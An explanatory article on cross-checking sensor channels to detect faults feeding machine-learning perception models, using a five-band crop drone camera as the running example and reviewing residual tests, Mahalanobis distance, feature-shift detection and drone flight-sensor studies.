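# Sensor agreement as a run-time check on machine-learning perception, with a multispectral crop drone as the example

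## What an agreement check is and what it compares

A multispectral crop drone is a small unmanned aircraft whose camera photographs a field in several narrow ranges of wavelength at once. Software joins the photographs into a map, and a trained model marks where the crop looks stressed, whether from disease, thirst or lack of nutrients. The grower works from this map. Nobody is on board to notice if the readings in one wavelength range go wrong during the flight, and on the finished map the error may look just like a patch of sick plants.

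An agreement check automatically tests for this kind of trouble. It compares measurements of the same plants taken at the same moment and raises an alarm when they are not related as expected. Aerospace engineers applied such checks to aircraft sensors decades ago, and much of the evidence on them still comes from aviation, driving and satellite imaging.

### Five bands and one map

*Estimating the full-period rice leaf area index* describes the RedEdge-P, a common research camera, as five miniature cameras, each with its own filter. Each one records a band, a narrow range of wavelengths. Each band is a channel, meaning one stream of measurements of the scene. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would be another channel if the drone carried one. Because each band has its own camera, one can fail while the other four keep recording.

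*Advances in UAV Remote Sensing for Monitoring Crop Water and Nutrient Status* explains that a raw pixel value depends on the atmosphere and the sensor as well as the surface. Crews therefore convert it to reflectance, the share (from 0 to 1) of incoming light that a surface reflects in a given band. For the wheat flights in *MCVI-SANet* (2025), the crew photographed a calibration panel before each take-off, and a light sensor on the camera recorded the sunlight during the flight.

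Reflectance is informative about plants because of chlorophyll, which absorbs visible light but becomes almost transparent above 700 nanometres, according to Physics World's *Multispectral imaging flies high to help boost crop yields*. A healthy canopy is therefore dark in red and bright in near-infrared. The most common summary of that contrast is the NDVI, the normalized difference vegetation index, which *A UAV-Based Multispectral and RGB Dataset for Multi-Stage Paddy Crop Monitoring* (2026) describes as a widely used gauge of plant vigour:

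NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

The table below lists the RedEdge-P's bands with round reflectance values for a healthy canopy, invented for illustration. The last column shows the values for the same canopy if the near-infrared camera loses half its sensitivity after the crew photographs the calibration panel. If the loss came before that, the calibration would correct for it.

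| Band | Centre (nm) | Width (nm) | Healthy canopy | Same canopy, near-infrared reading halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 475 | 32 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Green | 560 | 27 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Red | 668 | 14 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Red edge | 717 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Near-infrared | 842 | 57 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| NDVI | | | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The index has dropped by a fifth even though the plants have not changed. This is the effect of a sensor fault, a defect in the measuring chain that makes a reading misrepresent the scene. Domajnko (2024), in *A review of fault types and analytical and hardware redundancy*, lists the usual forms. A bias is a constant offset, a drift is an offset that builds up gradually, and a gain fault, the kind shown in the table, multiplies every change by the wrong factor. Noise can swamp the signal, and in a complete failure the sensor outputs only a constant or noise. A band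 that has failed completely is easy to detect, but Domajnko describes bias as common and difficult to detect, and drift as hard to notice in its early stages.

A perception model uses the bands to infer what is in the scene. *Comparison of Deep Learning Frameworks For Rice Disease Mapping* (2026) describes a drone that recorded five bands from about 20 metres above Thai rice fields, and models that classified each pixel as healthy rice, mild bacterial blight, severe blight or background. Some versions of the models also received the NDVI as an input layer. That layer adds no independent evidence, because it is calculated from the red and near-infrared readings. If the red band fails, the NDVI layer will be wrong too, but it will still be consistent with the faulty red readings.

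Maps like these are meant to send someone into the field. Manal Elarab of the camera maker MicaSense told Physics World that reflectance data should indicate a possible problem and not be treated as a diagnosis on its own. But people walk only to the places the map marks, so if a fault makes sick plants look healthy, those plants may go unexamined. Run-time monitors, including agreement checks, are of interest for this reason. They watch a model's inputs or outputs during use and raise an alarm when those inputs or outputs should not be trusted.

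### Why a good test score and a confident answer are not enough

Developers usually cite a model's accuracy on test images held out from training as evidence that it works. This average measures how often the model is right, but as Kalita and Singh (2026) point out in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, it does not show which individual predictions deserve trust. If working cameras took the drone's test images, the score also carries no information about a camera that has since broken.

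The model computes a new confidence score for every image, but that score can be high even when a sensor is failing. Most classifiers use a formula called softmax, which exponentiates the network's raw score for each class and divides the result by the sum across all classes, so that the final scores are positive and add up to one. Raw scores of 4 for "stressed" and 1 for "healthy" become 95% and 5%, whether the 4 came from blighted leaves or from a failing near-infrared camera, because no step in the calculation tests the input. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that such scores obey the axioms of probability but are not guaranteed to be calibrated. If they are calibrated, answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. A model that starts out well calibrated can lose that property when conditions move away from those of its training.

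Confidence still gives some indication of when a model is wrong. Kalita and Singh compared the plain softmax score with a more elaborate method that perturbs the image and counts how often the answer changes. On clean images, the softmax score was better at picking out errors in every family of models they tried. Under image noise, the perturbation method beat a comparable measure of confidence (the lead of the top raw score over the runner-up), and its advantage grew with the model's over-confidence. Confidence also falls when images are damaged. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared visible corruption of the image with unfamiliar subtypes of a familiar class, in cases where both reduced a model's accuracy equally. Corruption lowered average confidence by 17.3 points, but unfamiliar subtypes lowered it by only 9.9. In crop monitoring, an unfamiliar subtype would be a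 rice variety absent from the training data.

In some tasks, though, confidence fails as an alarm. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested it on a lidar-based detector that sometimes misses road users. Confidence scored 0.436, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect alarm scores 1. This is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so have a higher top confidence score. A missed pedestrian may also produce no detection, and so no confidence score to check.

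The experiment closest to a broken crop camera used EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in 13 bands. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) trained two models on intact images, then set one to six bands to zero at test time and measured the decline in accuracy and calibration. One model had a smaller worst-case calibration error than the other in all five paired runs. Five runs are few, but they suggest that how much a dead band distorts a model's confidence depends on the model as well as the fault, so a threshold tuned for one model may not suit its replacement.

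### Duplicates, unlike sensors and related quantities

Checking whether a reading is sound requires other information to compare it with. Engineers call this extra information redundancy, and it comes in three forms.

The simplest agreement check is duplication, in which several identical sensors measure one quantity and should give the same value. A ship's navigator with two chronometers (dual redundancy) can tell that something is wrong but not which clock to believe. A third chronometer (triple redundancy) lets two outvote one, within limits covered in the discussion of identification. Even identical sensors never match exactly, so the comparison needs a tolerance. *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems* (Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues, 2011) calculates the behaviour of two identical pressure altimeters with an alarm set at a difference of 9 metres. With the assumed noise and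 fault sizes, the alarm is on 99.95% of the time when a fault is present and 2.7% of the time when there is none. At twenty readings a second, that 2.7% means a false alarm about every two seconds. The numbers are illustrative, and a real design would set the tolerance differently, but it would still have to trade missed faults against false alarms.

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computing modules, each with three dissimilar processors, and a similar level of redundancy in its inertial and air-data sensors. Wheeler and colleagues call such physical redundancy impractical for unmanned aircraft because of its size, weight, power consumption and cost. Identical sensors also share weaknesses, so ice that blocks one pressure port can block the port beside it.

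A designer can reduce that last risk by measuring one quantity with different kinds of sensor. For example, an aircraft can measure its altitude from air pressure and from satellite positioning, and ice that disrupts the pressure reading does not affect the satellite receiver. A car can measure the distance to an obstacle with lidar and with a pair of cameras. However, different kinds of sensor have different errors, time delays and units, which the designer has to reconcile before comparing their readings. *Adaptive Fault Detection exploiting Redundancy with Uncertainties in Space and Time* (2019) uses transfer functions to convert different signals into a common domain before comparing them.

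Analytical redundancy goes further by comparing sensors that measure different quantities, using a physical or learned relation between those quantities. For example, an aircraft flying at 45 metres per second with its path tilted half a degree upward gains about 0.39 metres of height every second. Its airspeed and path angle therefore predict what the altimeter should show, without a second altimeter. Chow (1980) stated the idea in general form in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*. The thesis distinguishes direct redundancy, which relates readings taken at one instant, from temporal redundancy, which relates readings across time. An example of temporal redundancy is that velocity now must equal velocity a moment ago plus acceleration times the interval. Duplicate sensors are a special case of direct redundancy in which the relation is equality.

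The bands of a crop camera are analytically redundant. Each measures a different quantity, so "agreement" between them means that they keep their usual relation, not that their readings match. Over green plants, reflectance rises from red through red edge to near-infrared, as in the healthy column of the table, where the values are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45. With the fault, the first two values are unchanged but near-infrared falls to 0.225, below the red edge, which is odd for a canopy that reflects so little red.

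This does not show in any single band. A near-infrared reflectance of 0.225 is ordinary in a field that includes sparse rows and bare soil. The reading is normal under the marginal distribution (how one channel's values are spread when the other channels are ignored) but abnormal under the conditional distribution (how they are spread given the values of the other channels). A monitor that checks each band against its own usual range uses only the marginal distribution, while an agreement check uses the conditional one. It usually does this by computing a residual, which is a channel's reading minus the value predicted for it from the other channels.

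A broken relation is stronger evidence of a fault when the relation itself is more reliable. Chow contrasted two links between an aircraft's velocity and its acceleration. The kinematic link holds by definition, but the aerodynamic link relies on empirical curves that can be rather inaccurate, so a check built on it will react to errors in the curves as well as to faults. The relation between crop bands is also empirical. No law fixes near-infrared reflectance once red and red edge are given, so developers learn the relation from past flights over certain crops, soils and growth stages. It is also specific to a camera. The Parrot Sequoia+ in *Sentinel-2 and Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Imagery for Irrigation Scheduling* records near-infrared around 790 nanometres, whereas the RedEdge-P's band is centred on 842, so a relation learned on one camera should be refitted before it is used on the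 other.

### What can be wrong, and what the check registers

If the stress map is wrong, the sensor may be at fault, as in the table. The camera may also be working correctly but imaging something absent from the model's training data, such as a new crop variety or a flooded field. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The model may also be wrong even when the readings are sound and the scene is familiar, perhaps because it learned to treat the shadow of a hedge as disease.

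An agreement check on the bands directly tests for only the first of these, sensor faults. It measures whether the readings fit together, and a fault in one band disturbs the fit immediately. It does not examine the model's reasoning. It detects distribution shift only if the new scene alters the relation between bands. A flooded field probably does, since water reflects little near-infrared, but a new variety with the same spectrum and different symptoms does not. An alarm therefore does not show whether the camera or the field has changed. Chow's thesis had already used "failure" to cover both cases, since the term includes a change in operating conditions even when no part has broken.

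An experiment on runway detection shows how much a monitor's performance can depend on which data it checks. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, gave a network images from simulated landing approaches and added corruptions such as blur, fog and noise. One of their monitors measured four simple properties of the incoming image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected anything outside the usual range. Another compared values from the network's last internal layer with those typical of correct detections. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The input monitor rejected all of these wrong images, while the internal monitor caught only a small share of them, equal to less than 5% of all images at that noise level.

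The input monitor also rejected practically all of the images with the lightest noise, although the network was still right on 68% of them. An input monitor responds to damaged data whether or not the damage affects the model's output. On uncorrupted test images, the network was wrong 20.2% of the time. With all three of the study's monitors running together (the third checked the aircraft's position and attitude), 10.5% of the images were still errors that got through, and the system rejected another 31.1% that the network had handled correctly. None of these monitors was an agreement check, since the input monitor tested each property separately. But a check on a crop camera's bands also reads inputs, so it will probably respond quickly to a damaged reading too, without being able to tell whether the model would have handled it correctly.

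Detection means establishing that something is wrong, and identification means establishing which channel or component is wrong. The broken order in the table is enough for detection but not for identification, because it does not show whether the near-infrared reads too low or the red edge too high. The method also assumes that the channels do not all fail together. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause makes several channels wrong at the same time. On a drone, the obvious candidate is a faulty light sensor. If it scales all five bands by the same factor, the ratios between them do not change, and neither does the NDVI.

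### Comparing readings or comparing outputs

A designer can compare the sensors at two points. The first is before the perception model runs, using the raw readings or, in practice on a crop drone, readings converted to reflectance. This comparison requires an explicit relation between the different quantities the sensors measure, and its result is closely tied to the sensor hardware.

The comparison can also be made at the outputs. One model might map stress from blue, green and red, another from red edge and near-infrared, and the monitor would compare the two maps. The conversion problem disappears, because "stressed" means the same in both maps. But a disagreement can now come from a sensor, the scene or either model's reasoning, so the comparison covers more of the ways a map can be wrong, while an alarm is less useful for finding the cause. The results can also differ when nothing is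 faulty. Physics World reports a wheat study in which maps of common indices such as the NDVI showed no problem, while red-edge data revealed a small patch that turned out to have a viral infection. A monitor that required those two results to match would have raised an alarm about a camera that was working properly.

Some checks are mixed and compare a model's output with another sensor's readings. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), describes a system that compares the geometry of a segmented road scene with lidar points. Another system in the survey runs an object detector on two cameras and treats inconsistencies between the results as a sign of missed objects.

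### Its place among run-time monitors

The survey sorts monitors by where they attach to the system. Internal monitoring trains the model itself to estimate its uncertainty or decline to answer. External monitors check the model's inputs, hidden layers or outputs, or compare its predictions with signals from other sensors. Agreement checks include the monitors that compare predictions with other sensors and some of those that check inputs. Ferreira and colleagues rate comparison with other sensors as very powerful, but mainly for tasks with a geometrical component, since simple sensor signals cannot confirm a purely semantic label. That limit applies to the drone, whose bands can be used to check one another's reflectance readings but not the label "stressed". Dario and colleagues instead sort monitors by threat. Their first category tests whether the system is inside its specified operating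 conditions, their second whether the input resembles the training data, and their third whether the model's internal values or outputs look like those of a failure. Agreement checks have no category of their own, but a comparison of readings fits best in the second and a comparison of outputs in the third, so a drone could sensibly use both. Yatbaz and colleagues object that extra sensors bought purely for monitoring are not always worth their cost in production vehicles. This objection has less force for a multispectral camera, which already has its five bands.

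## Predicting one channel from the others

A check that compares readings before the perception model runs usually works with residuals. For channel j the residual is

r_j = x_j − f_j(other channels)

where x_j is the reading and f_j the function that predicts it. Suppose that f_j for the near-infrared band returns 0.45 when the other four bands have the values of the healthy canopy in the earlier table. While the camera works, the residual is close to zero. When the near-infrared reading drops to 0.225, the residual drops to −0.225. To decide whether that is large, a developer has to know how far f_j usually misses.

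### From sound flights to an alarm

Building the check starts with data from flights on which every band worked. These flights should cover the conditions in which the drone will later fly, since f_j may not be accurate outside them. If a band was already drifting during these flights, the fit will include the drift, and the check will treat it as normal.

The developer then fits f_j. With five bands, linear regression is a natural start. The prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the other four readings, and the software chooses the constant and weights that minimize the sum of squared residuals. If the relation is curved, or differs between soil and leaves, a more flexible function will predict better but will need more data.

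The developer should then measure σ_j, the standard deviation of the residual on sound data, using whole flights left out of the fit. Holding back random pixels instead would make σ_j too small for a new field, because a pixel's neighbours in the same photograph are almost copies of it.

The threshold depends on the false-alarm rate that the user will accept. If sound residuals have a normal distribution, 1% of them lie more than 2.58σ_j from zero and 0.1% lie more than 3.29σ_j away. Real residuals often include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, for instance at the edges of shadows, so it is safer to sort the sound residuals by absolute value and set the threshold so that the chosen share exceeds it. For a rate of 0.1%, this takes at least several thousand residuals.

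The acceptable false-alarm rate for each band also depends on the number of tests. Testing five bands at 1% each can produce a false alarm on up to 5% of readings. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall rate by the number of tests, so an overall rate of 1% leaves 0.2% for each band and moves the threshold to 3.09σ_j. Repeated testing over time also makes false alarms more likely, and *Sequential Outlier Detection in Non-Stationary Time Series* (2025) calls this accumulation of error probabilities a serious issue for sensors that record at high frequency. Even at a rate of 0.1% per band, a map of 10,000 plots from a faultless flight would show about ten false alarms in each band.

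Checking whether a disturbance persists removes many false alarms, because a glint of sunlight affects one photograph while a damaged filter affects every photograph from then on. A simple rule is to raise the alarm only after three residuals in a row exceed the threshold. If each residual has a 1% chance of exceeding it by chance, independently of the others, the probability that three in a row do so is one in a million. Successive residuals are rarely independent, so the true rate will be higher.

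The rule has a weakness, which is that it ignores any bias too small to cross the threshold. The CUSUM, or cumulative sum, adds up small deviations instead. One version is

C_new = max(0, C_old + r_j/σ_j − 0.5)

with an alarm when C exceeds 5. Under a working camera the subtraction of 0.5 keeps pulling the sum back to zero. A lasting bias of one σ_j adds 0.5 per reading on average and sets off the alarm after about ten readings, although few of those readings would have crossed a threshold of 3.29σ_j. A second sum with the sign reversed covers negative biases. The EWMA chart, an exponentially weighted moving average, does a similar job by averaging the residuals with less weight on the older ones. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) names these two as the standard online tests for a shift in the mean, and notes that they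 detect a change without attributing it to a cause.

### What correlation is worth

The benefit of using the other channels can be worked out exactly for the simplest case. Let x₁ and x₂ be two channels, measured from their means, that both have spread s and have correlation ρ with each other. The best linear prediction of x₁ is ρx₂, so the residual is x₁ − ρx₂. Its variance is

s² − 2ρ(ρs²) + ρ²s² = s²(1 − ρ²)

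where the first term is the variance of x₁, the second comes from the covariance of the two channels, and the third is the variance of ρx₂. The spread of the residual is therefore s√(1 − ρ²).

Suppose a fault adds an error of size s to x₁. In x₁ alone, this is a shift of one standard deviation, and about a third of fault-free readings are at least that far from the mean. At ρ = 0.95, the residual's standard deviation is only 0.31s, so the same error shifts the residual by 3.2 standard deviations. Without a fault, a residual that large occurs about once in 700 readings.

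| Correlation ρ | Spread of the residual | Error of size s, in residual spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00s | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87s | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.60s | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.44s | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.31s | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.14s | 7.1 |

Most of the gain comes at the highest correlations in the table. A correlation of 0.5 barely helps, while going from 0.95 to 0.99 more than doubles the visibility of the error. At ρ = 0 the best prediction is the channel's mean, so the agreement check becomes an ordinary range check. As ρ approaches 1, the spread of the residual approaches zero, and in principle the smallest error would stand out. Real channels don't reach ρ = 1 because each has its own noise. For example, if two identical altimeters each have independent noise of spread n, the difference between their readings has a spread of n√2, however closely both follow the true altitude.

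The formula extends to any number of predictors if ρ is replaced by R, the correlation between the channel and its best linear prediction from all the others. Suppose near-infrared reflectance over a mixed crop field has a mean of 0.35 and a spread of 0.10, with R = 0.95. The faulty reading of 0.225 is then 1.25 spreads below the mean, which is unremarkable, but it is 7.2 residual spreads below the predicted value of 0.45.

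The correlation coefficient R depends on how much reflectance varies across the field, as well as on how accurately f_j predicts it. In the mixed field, the residual has a spread of 0.031. In a very uniform field, the near-infrared spread might be only 0.04, and if the residual's spread is still 0.031, R falls to about 0.6. The check detects an error of 0.1 just as well in both fields because the residual's spread is the same. Developers comparing two checks should therefore compare residual spreads in units of reflectance.

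An error in a predictor matters nearly as much as one in the predicted channel. If x₂ is wrong by s, the residual of x₁ moves by ρs in the opposite direction, so one fault disturbs several residuals and finding the faulty channel takes a further step. In machinery, a fault can also disturb several residuals by spreading from one variable to another. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that relations between sensors, including physical coupling and direct influence, allow this spread. The five cameras on a drone do not influence one another in this way, so a fault in one reaches the other bands' residuals only through the predictions.

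### Why averaging helps, and where it stops helping

Averaging many residuals can reveal a bias too small to stand out in a single one. In the mixed field, a near-infrared bias of 0.01 is about a third of the 0.031 spread of a single residual. If the errors of 100 residuals are independent, their average has a spread of 0.031/√100, or 0.0031. Averaging does not shrink the bias, so it is 3.2 times the spread of the average.

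Errors within a plot are seldom independent, though. The whole plot may be wetter than the flights used for the fit, or the sun may stand lower, and then f_j misses in the same direction at every pixel. If any two of the n errors have correlation c, the variance of the average is

σ²[c + (1 − c)/n]

With c = 0.1 and n = 100, the spread of the average is 0.0103 instead of 0.0031, so the bias of 0.01 is only about as large as the spread. The average of the hundred residuals is about as precise as an average of nine independent ones. Adding more pixels hardly helps, because the spread cannot fall below σ√c, here 0.0099. Most sensors do not record independent observations, and a method has to account for that (*Sequential Outlier Detection in Non-Stationary Time Series*). The easiest way on a drone is to compute plot averages on the sound flights and measure their spread directly, without dividing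 by √n.

Averaging also dilutes a fault that affects only part of an image, such as a single dead row of pixels, and it delays the check until all the readings to be averaged are in.

### A satellite band rebuilt from its neighbours

Users of MODIS, an imaging instrument on NASA's Aqua satellite, have a practical reason to ask how well one band can be predicted from others. The instrument's band 6, at 1,640 nanometres, has failed detectors, which leave dead lines across the image. *An Artificial Neural Network Algorithm to Retrieve Chlorophyll a* (2022) left the band out for this reason. Other researchers fill in the lines from the working bands, especially band 7, which is next to band 6 in the shortwave infrared and correlates closely with it.

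Nobody can check the filled-in values on Aqua because the true ones are missing, so Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *Missing Data Reconstruction in Remote Sensing image*, used the similar MODIS instrument on the Terra satellite. They blanked out lines in an image from Terra's band 6, rebuilt them by several methods and compared the results with the original. A single fit on band 7 reached a correlation of 0.967 with the original and a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a logarithmic measure of error) of 40.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1% of the full brightness scale. A method that fits each type of land cover separately reached 0.985 and 43.5 decibels. The team's neural network did best, with 0.989 and 44.6 decibels, or an error of about 0.6%. If these averages include the intact lines, the error on the rebuilt lines alone is larger.

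The single fit left visible stripes. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the relation between bands 6 and 7 depends on many factors and is not simply linear. The same is probably true over a field where soil shows between the rows, so separate fits for soil and canopy are worth trying before a more complex model.

Some of the neural network's advantage would not carry over to an agreement check, because the network uses the intact parts of band 6 as well as the other bands. That is sensible for filling gaps when the neighbouring lines are sound. But if a drone's whole near-infrared camera loses sensitivity, the neighbouring pixels are wrong too, and a prediction that uses them will partly reproduce the fault. For a check, f_j should therefore use only the other channels.

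The satellite case was a test of prediction, not of fault detection, because the researchers already knew which lines were dead. If software repairs a crop map in the same way, it computes the near-infrared values from the other bands, so their agreement with those bands is no longer evidence that they are correct.

### Several channels at once

Five bands give five residuals, and a single measure for all of them is often more convenient. The Mahalanobis distance is the most common one. It measures how far a set of readings lies from the mean of the sound data, in units that allow for the spread of each channel and the correlations between them:

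D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of readings, μ the list of their means, and S the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels varies together. For two channels with equal spread, whose readings lie a and b spreads from their means, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²)

When two channels have a correlation of ρ = 0.95, D is 1.0 if both read one standard deviation above their means, and 6.3 if one reads a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the centre. With five bands and normally distributed data, a threshold of about 4.5 on D gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

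Rearranging the formula shows what the distance contains:

D² = b² + (a − ρb)²/(1 − ρ²)

The second term is the squared residual of the first channel, in units of its own spread. The first term is the squared deviation of the other channel from its mean. So D grows when the relation between the channels breaks down, but also when the readings are unusual but consistent. If both channels read three spreads above their means, D is 3.0 even though they agree. An exceptionally bright field could therefore bring a check based on D close to an alarm.

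Reconstruction from principal components avoids this to some extent. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which sound data vary most. For the two channels above, the first component is the direction in which both rise together, and it accounts for 97.5% of the variance. The check rebuilds the readings from that component alone and measures the error, which is the distance between the rebuilt readings and the real ones. The error is zero when both channels are three spreads above their means, but when one is a spread above and the other a spread below, the reconstruction puts both at their means and the error is 6.3 times its normal spread.

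With more channels, the developer has to decide how many components to keep. If there are too many, the reconstruction will reproduce faults, and if there are too few, ordinary variation between fields will count as error. A fault that moves the readings along a retained component produces no error. Autoencoders, which are neural networks trained to compress and rebuild their input, apply the same idea to curved relations, and the developer still has to decide how much to compress.

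### Comparing whole distributions

Testing residuals one at a time can miss a fault that doesn't change their average. If a camera becomes noisier, for instance, its residuals scatter more widely around zero, but many stay below the threshold. A test on conditional distributions compares a batch of new readings with a batch of fault-free ones to check for any change in the distribution of channel j given the other channels.

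Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, worked out such tests for sensor networks under attack. Their null hypothesis for channel j is

q(x_j | other channels) = p(x_j | other channels), for every value of the other channels

where p is the distribution of the sound batch and q that of the new one. They had in mind an attacker who controls one sensor and replays yesterday's data from it. The replayed values have the right marginal distribution, so a test of that sensor alone finds nothing wrong, but they no longer follow the other sensors. On a crop drone no attacker is needed. Software that paired each near-infrared photograph with the red photograph of a different plot would have the same effect.

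The most successful of their tests fits a multivariate normal distribution to each batch, takes the slope of each log density in the direction of channel j, and averages the squared difference between the two slopes. For a normal distribution the slope equals −r_j/σ_j², so the test compares residuals from two versions of the relation, one learned from the sound batch and one from the new batch.

Kulinski and colleagues tried it on 25 simulated sensors, with four patterns of dependence between them. In half of the trials they shuffled one sensor's values, which keeps its marginal distribution but destroys its relation to the others. They also varied the strength of that relation. They measured it by mutual information, which is how much can be learned about one sensor from the others. The correlations in the second column below come from the formula for normally distributed data, in which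 mutual information, in natural-log units, equals −½ ln(1 − R²). An alarm was right only if it named the correct sensor. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of faults that led to a right alarm.

| Mutual information | Equivalent correlation R | Precision | Recall | Recall of a marginal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
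| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

A correlation of 0.57 would hardly help with a single reading, as the earlier table shows. The test does well at 0.57 because it uses a whole batch, in which the loss of the correlation is detectable even when each reading is plausible. At 0.14, the correlation is too weak for its loss to be detected reliably. A version that compared each reading with its nearest neighbours in the data, instead of assuming a normal distribution, found more of the faults at 0.14 (recall 0.36), but fewer than half of its alarms were correct, and it took about fifty times as long.

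Choosing the batch size involves a trade-off between missed faults and false alarms. In a simulated stream with three faulty sensors that all depended on one another, a batch of 200 readings gave a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.63 for detecting that something was wrong. A batch of 1,000 caught every fault, but precision fell to 0.60. Larger batches were mostly better for identifying the faulty sensors.

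These simulated readings were independent over time, but real readings are not, and the method largely failed on them. Kulinski and colleagues inserted the same kind of fault into records of household energy use, gas sensors and daily COVID-19 deaths. With the records in their natural order, the basic test raised an alarm in every trial. Its recall was 100% and its precision 50%, because half the trials contained a fault. The data were changing anyway, and the test could not distinguish those changes from the inserted fault.

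The researchers then set the threshold from consecutive stretches of fault-free data to allow for ordinary change. This raised the threshold so far that recall fell to 9% on the energy data, 2% on the gas data and zero on the COVID-19 data. When they shuffled the records in time and kept everything else the same, recall rose to between 83% and 100%, with a precision of about 75%. The relations between the channels were therefore strong enough for the test, which had failed because of the time order. A more flexible density model reached a recall of 63% on the unshuffled energy data, but its precision was 55%, little better than that of a permanent alarm, and it identified the right sensor in only 4% of cases.

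A drone's photographs also have a natural order, because the sun moves during the flight and the soil changes from one end of the field to the other. A test that compares the first half of a flight with the second could likewise mistake these changes for faults, and telling them apart requires separate methods.

Later research has raised the scores without solving this problem. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2023) presents DataFix, a method that trains a classifier to tell new readings from sound ones. If the classifier succeeds on readings it was not trained on, something has changed, and DataFix treats the channels the classifier relied on most as suspect. It removes those channels and retrains the classifier, repeating this until the classifier does no better than guessing. In the team's benchmark, DataFix beat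 the tests of Kulinski and colleagues even when those tests were given the true number of faulty channels.

*Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) presents FSL-Net, which replaces the repeated training with one network that has learned from 1,350 other datasets and needs no retraining for a new one. Its average F-1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.894. It was about as accurate as DataFix and ran about 36 times faster. Most importantly for agreement checks, both studies confirmed that when a fault changed only the relations between channels, methods that examine one channel at a time failed entirely, while the conditional tests found the fault.

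But the benchmark behind both studies splits each dataset at random into a sound half and a half to be tested. This removes the time order, so the scores are comparable to Kulinski and colleagues' shuffled trials, not to the trials where their tests failed. Detecting anomalies in data that change over time is still an open problem in the time-series literature. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) explains that data in transition mix old and new normal behaviour, which makes a real anomaly hard to recognise, and that predictors trained on past trends can accidentally adapt to a recurring anomaly. According to *MORA* (2026), current methods either update the detector when the data shift or try to make its scores insensitive to shifts, and many do so without determining whether the deviation was harmless drift or a true anomaly. Updating is the riskier choice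 for a camera check, because the detector could adapt to a slowly failing band as if it were harmless drift.

### Trials on drone flight sensors

Correlation-based checks have been applied to drones for years, but they cover the sensors used to fly the aircraft. *Online Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Vehicles* (Khalastchi, Kaminka and colleagues, 2011) applies the Mahalanobis distance to 23 measurements from a flight simulator, including airspeed, altitude and heading. The software uses changes in the readings rather than the readings themselves. It keeps a sliding window of recent data, groups the channels that correlate within it, and sets the threshold for each group at the largest distance found in the window.

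The grouping matters because correlations change during a flight. In level flight, moving the stick to raise the nose changes the height, but when the aircraft is rolled steeply, the same movement changes the heading. A version that used all channels at once and compared each reading with a complete record of an earlier flight raised the alarm constantly. A version with the sliding window but no grouping hardly ever raised it, even during faults.

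The full method detected every fault in 15 simulated flights, with a false-alarm rate of 0.064. At four readings a second, that is about one false alarm every four seconds. A fault counted as detected if the software flagged at least one of the 140 readings taken during its 35 seconds. An alarm that flagged 6.4% of readings at random would almost certainly have detected every fault too. Before anyone could use the method on a real flight, it would need a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only when flags persist across several readings.

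Khalastchi and colleagues also had data from two real flights, into which the manufacturer had inserted simulated faults. In one flight, a channel that had little correlation with any other froze at a permissible value. To catch the fault, the team had to lower the correlation required to group channels. This let in unrelated channels and raised the false-alarm rate to just over 0.09, the highest in the study. The case corresponds to the ρ = 0 end of the correlation table, where the other channels add noise to the comparison and almost no information.

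*Real-Time Sensor Fault Detection in Drones* (Roshanski, Roshanski and Kalech, 2024) used far more real data, from 30 flights of one quadcopter model totalling about 17 hours. The data covered 11 channels from the accelerometer, gyroscope, magnetometer, barometer and thermometer. The method looks for three suspicious patterns in each channel (a constant value, a drift and an abrupt jump) rather than computing residuals. When it finds one, it checks the channels that correlate with that channel. If a correlated channel is behaving as it did alongside the same pattern in earlier fault-free flights, the software treats the pattern as normal. Otherwise it flags the sensor.

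Their best version also learns the normal size of each pattern, such as the range of slopes in one channel while another fluctuates within certain limits. It detected 98% of faults and identified the faulty sensor, with false alarms in 0.03% of time windows. With ten-second windows, that would be about two false alarms in 17 hours. A simpler version, which learned its correlations only from the current window, had the lowest detection rate of the four the team compared. Short windows produce accidental correlations and miss real ones, so data from earlier flights helped here.

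The faults were artificial, since none of the 30 flights included a real one, and they were large. Each inserted drift followed the steepest slope the sensor had shown in normal flight, and each jump matched the largest on record. Frozen channels stayed at a fixed value such as zero or the sensor's maximum. None of the faults was a slow drift, so the 98% gives little indication of how such a check would perform on a camera band that loses a few per cent of its sensitivity over a season.

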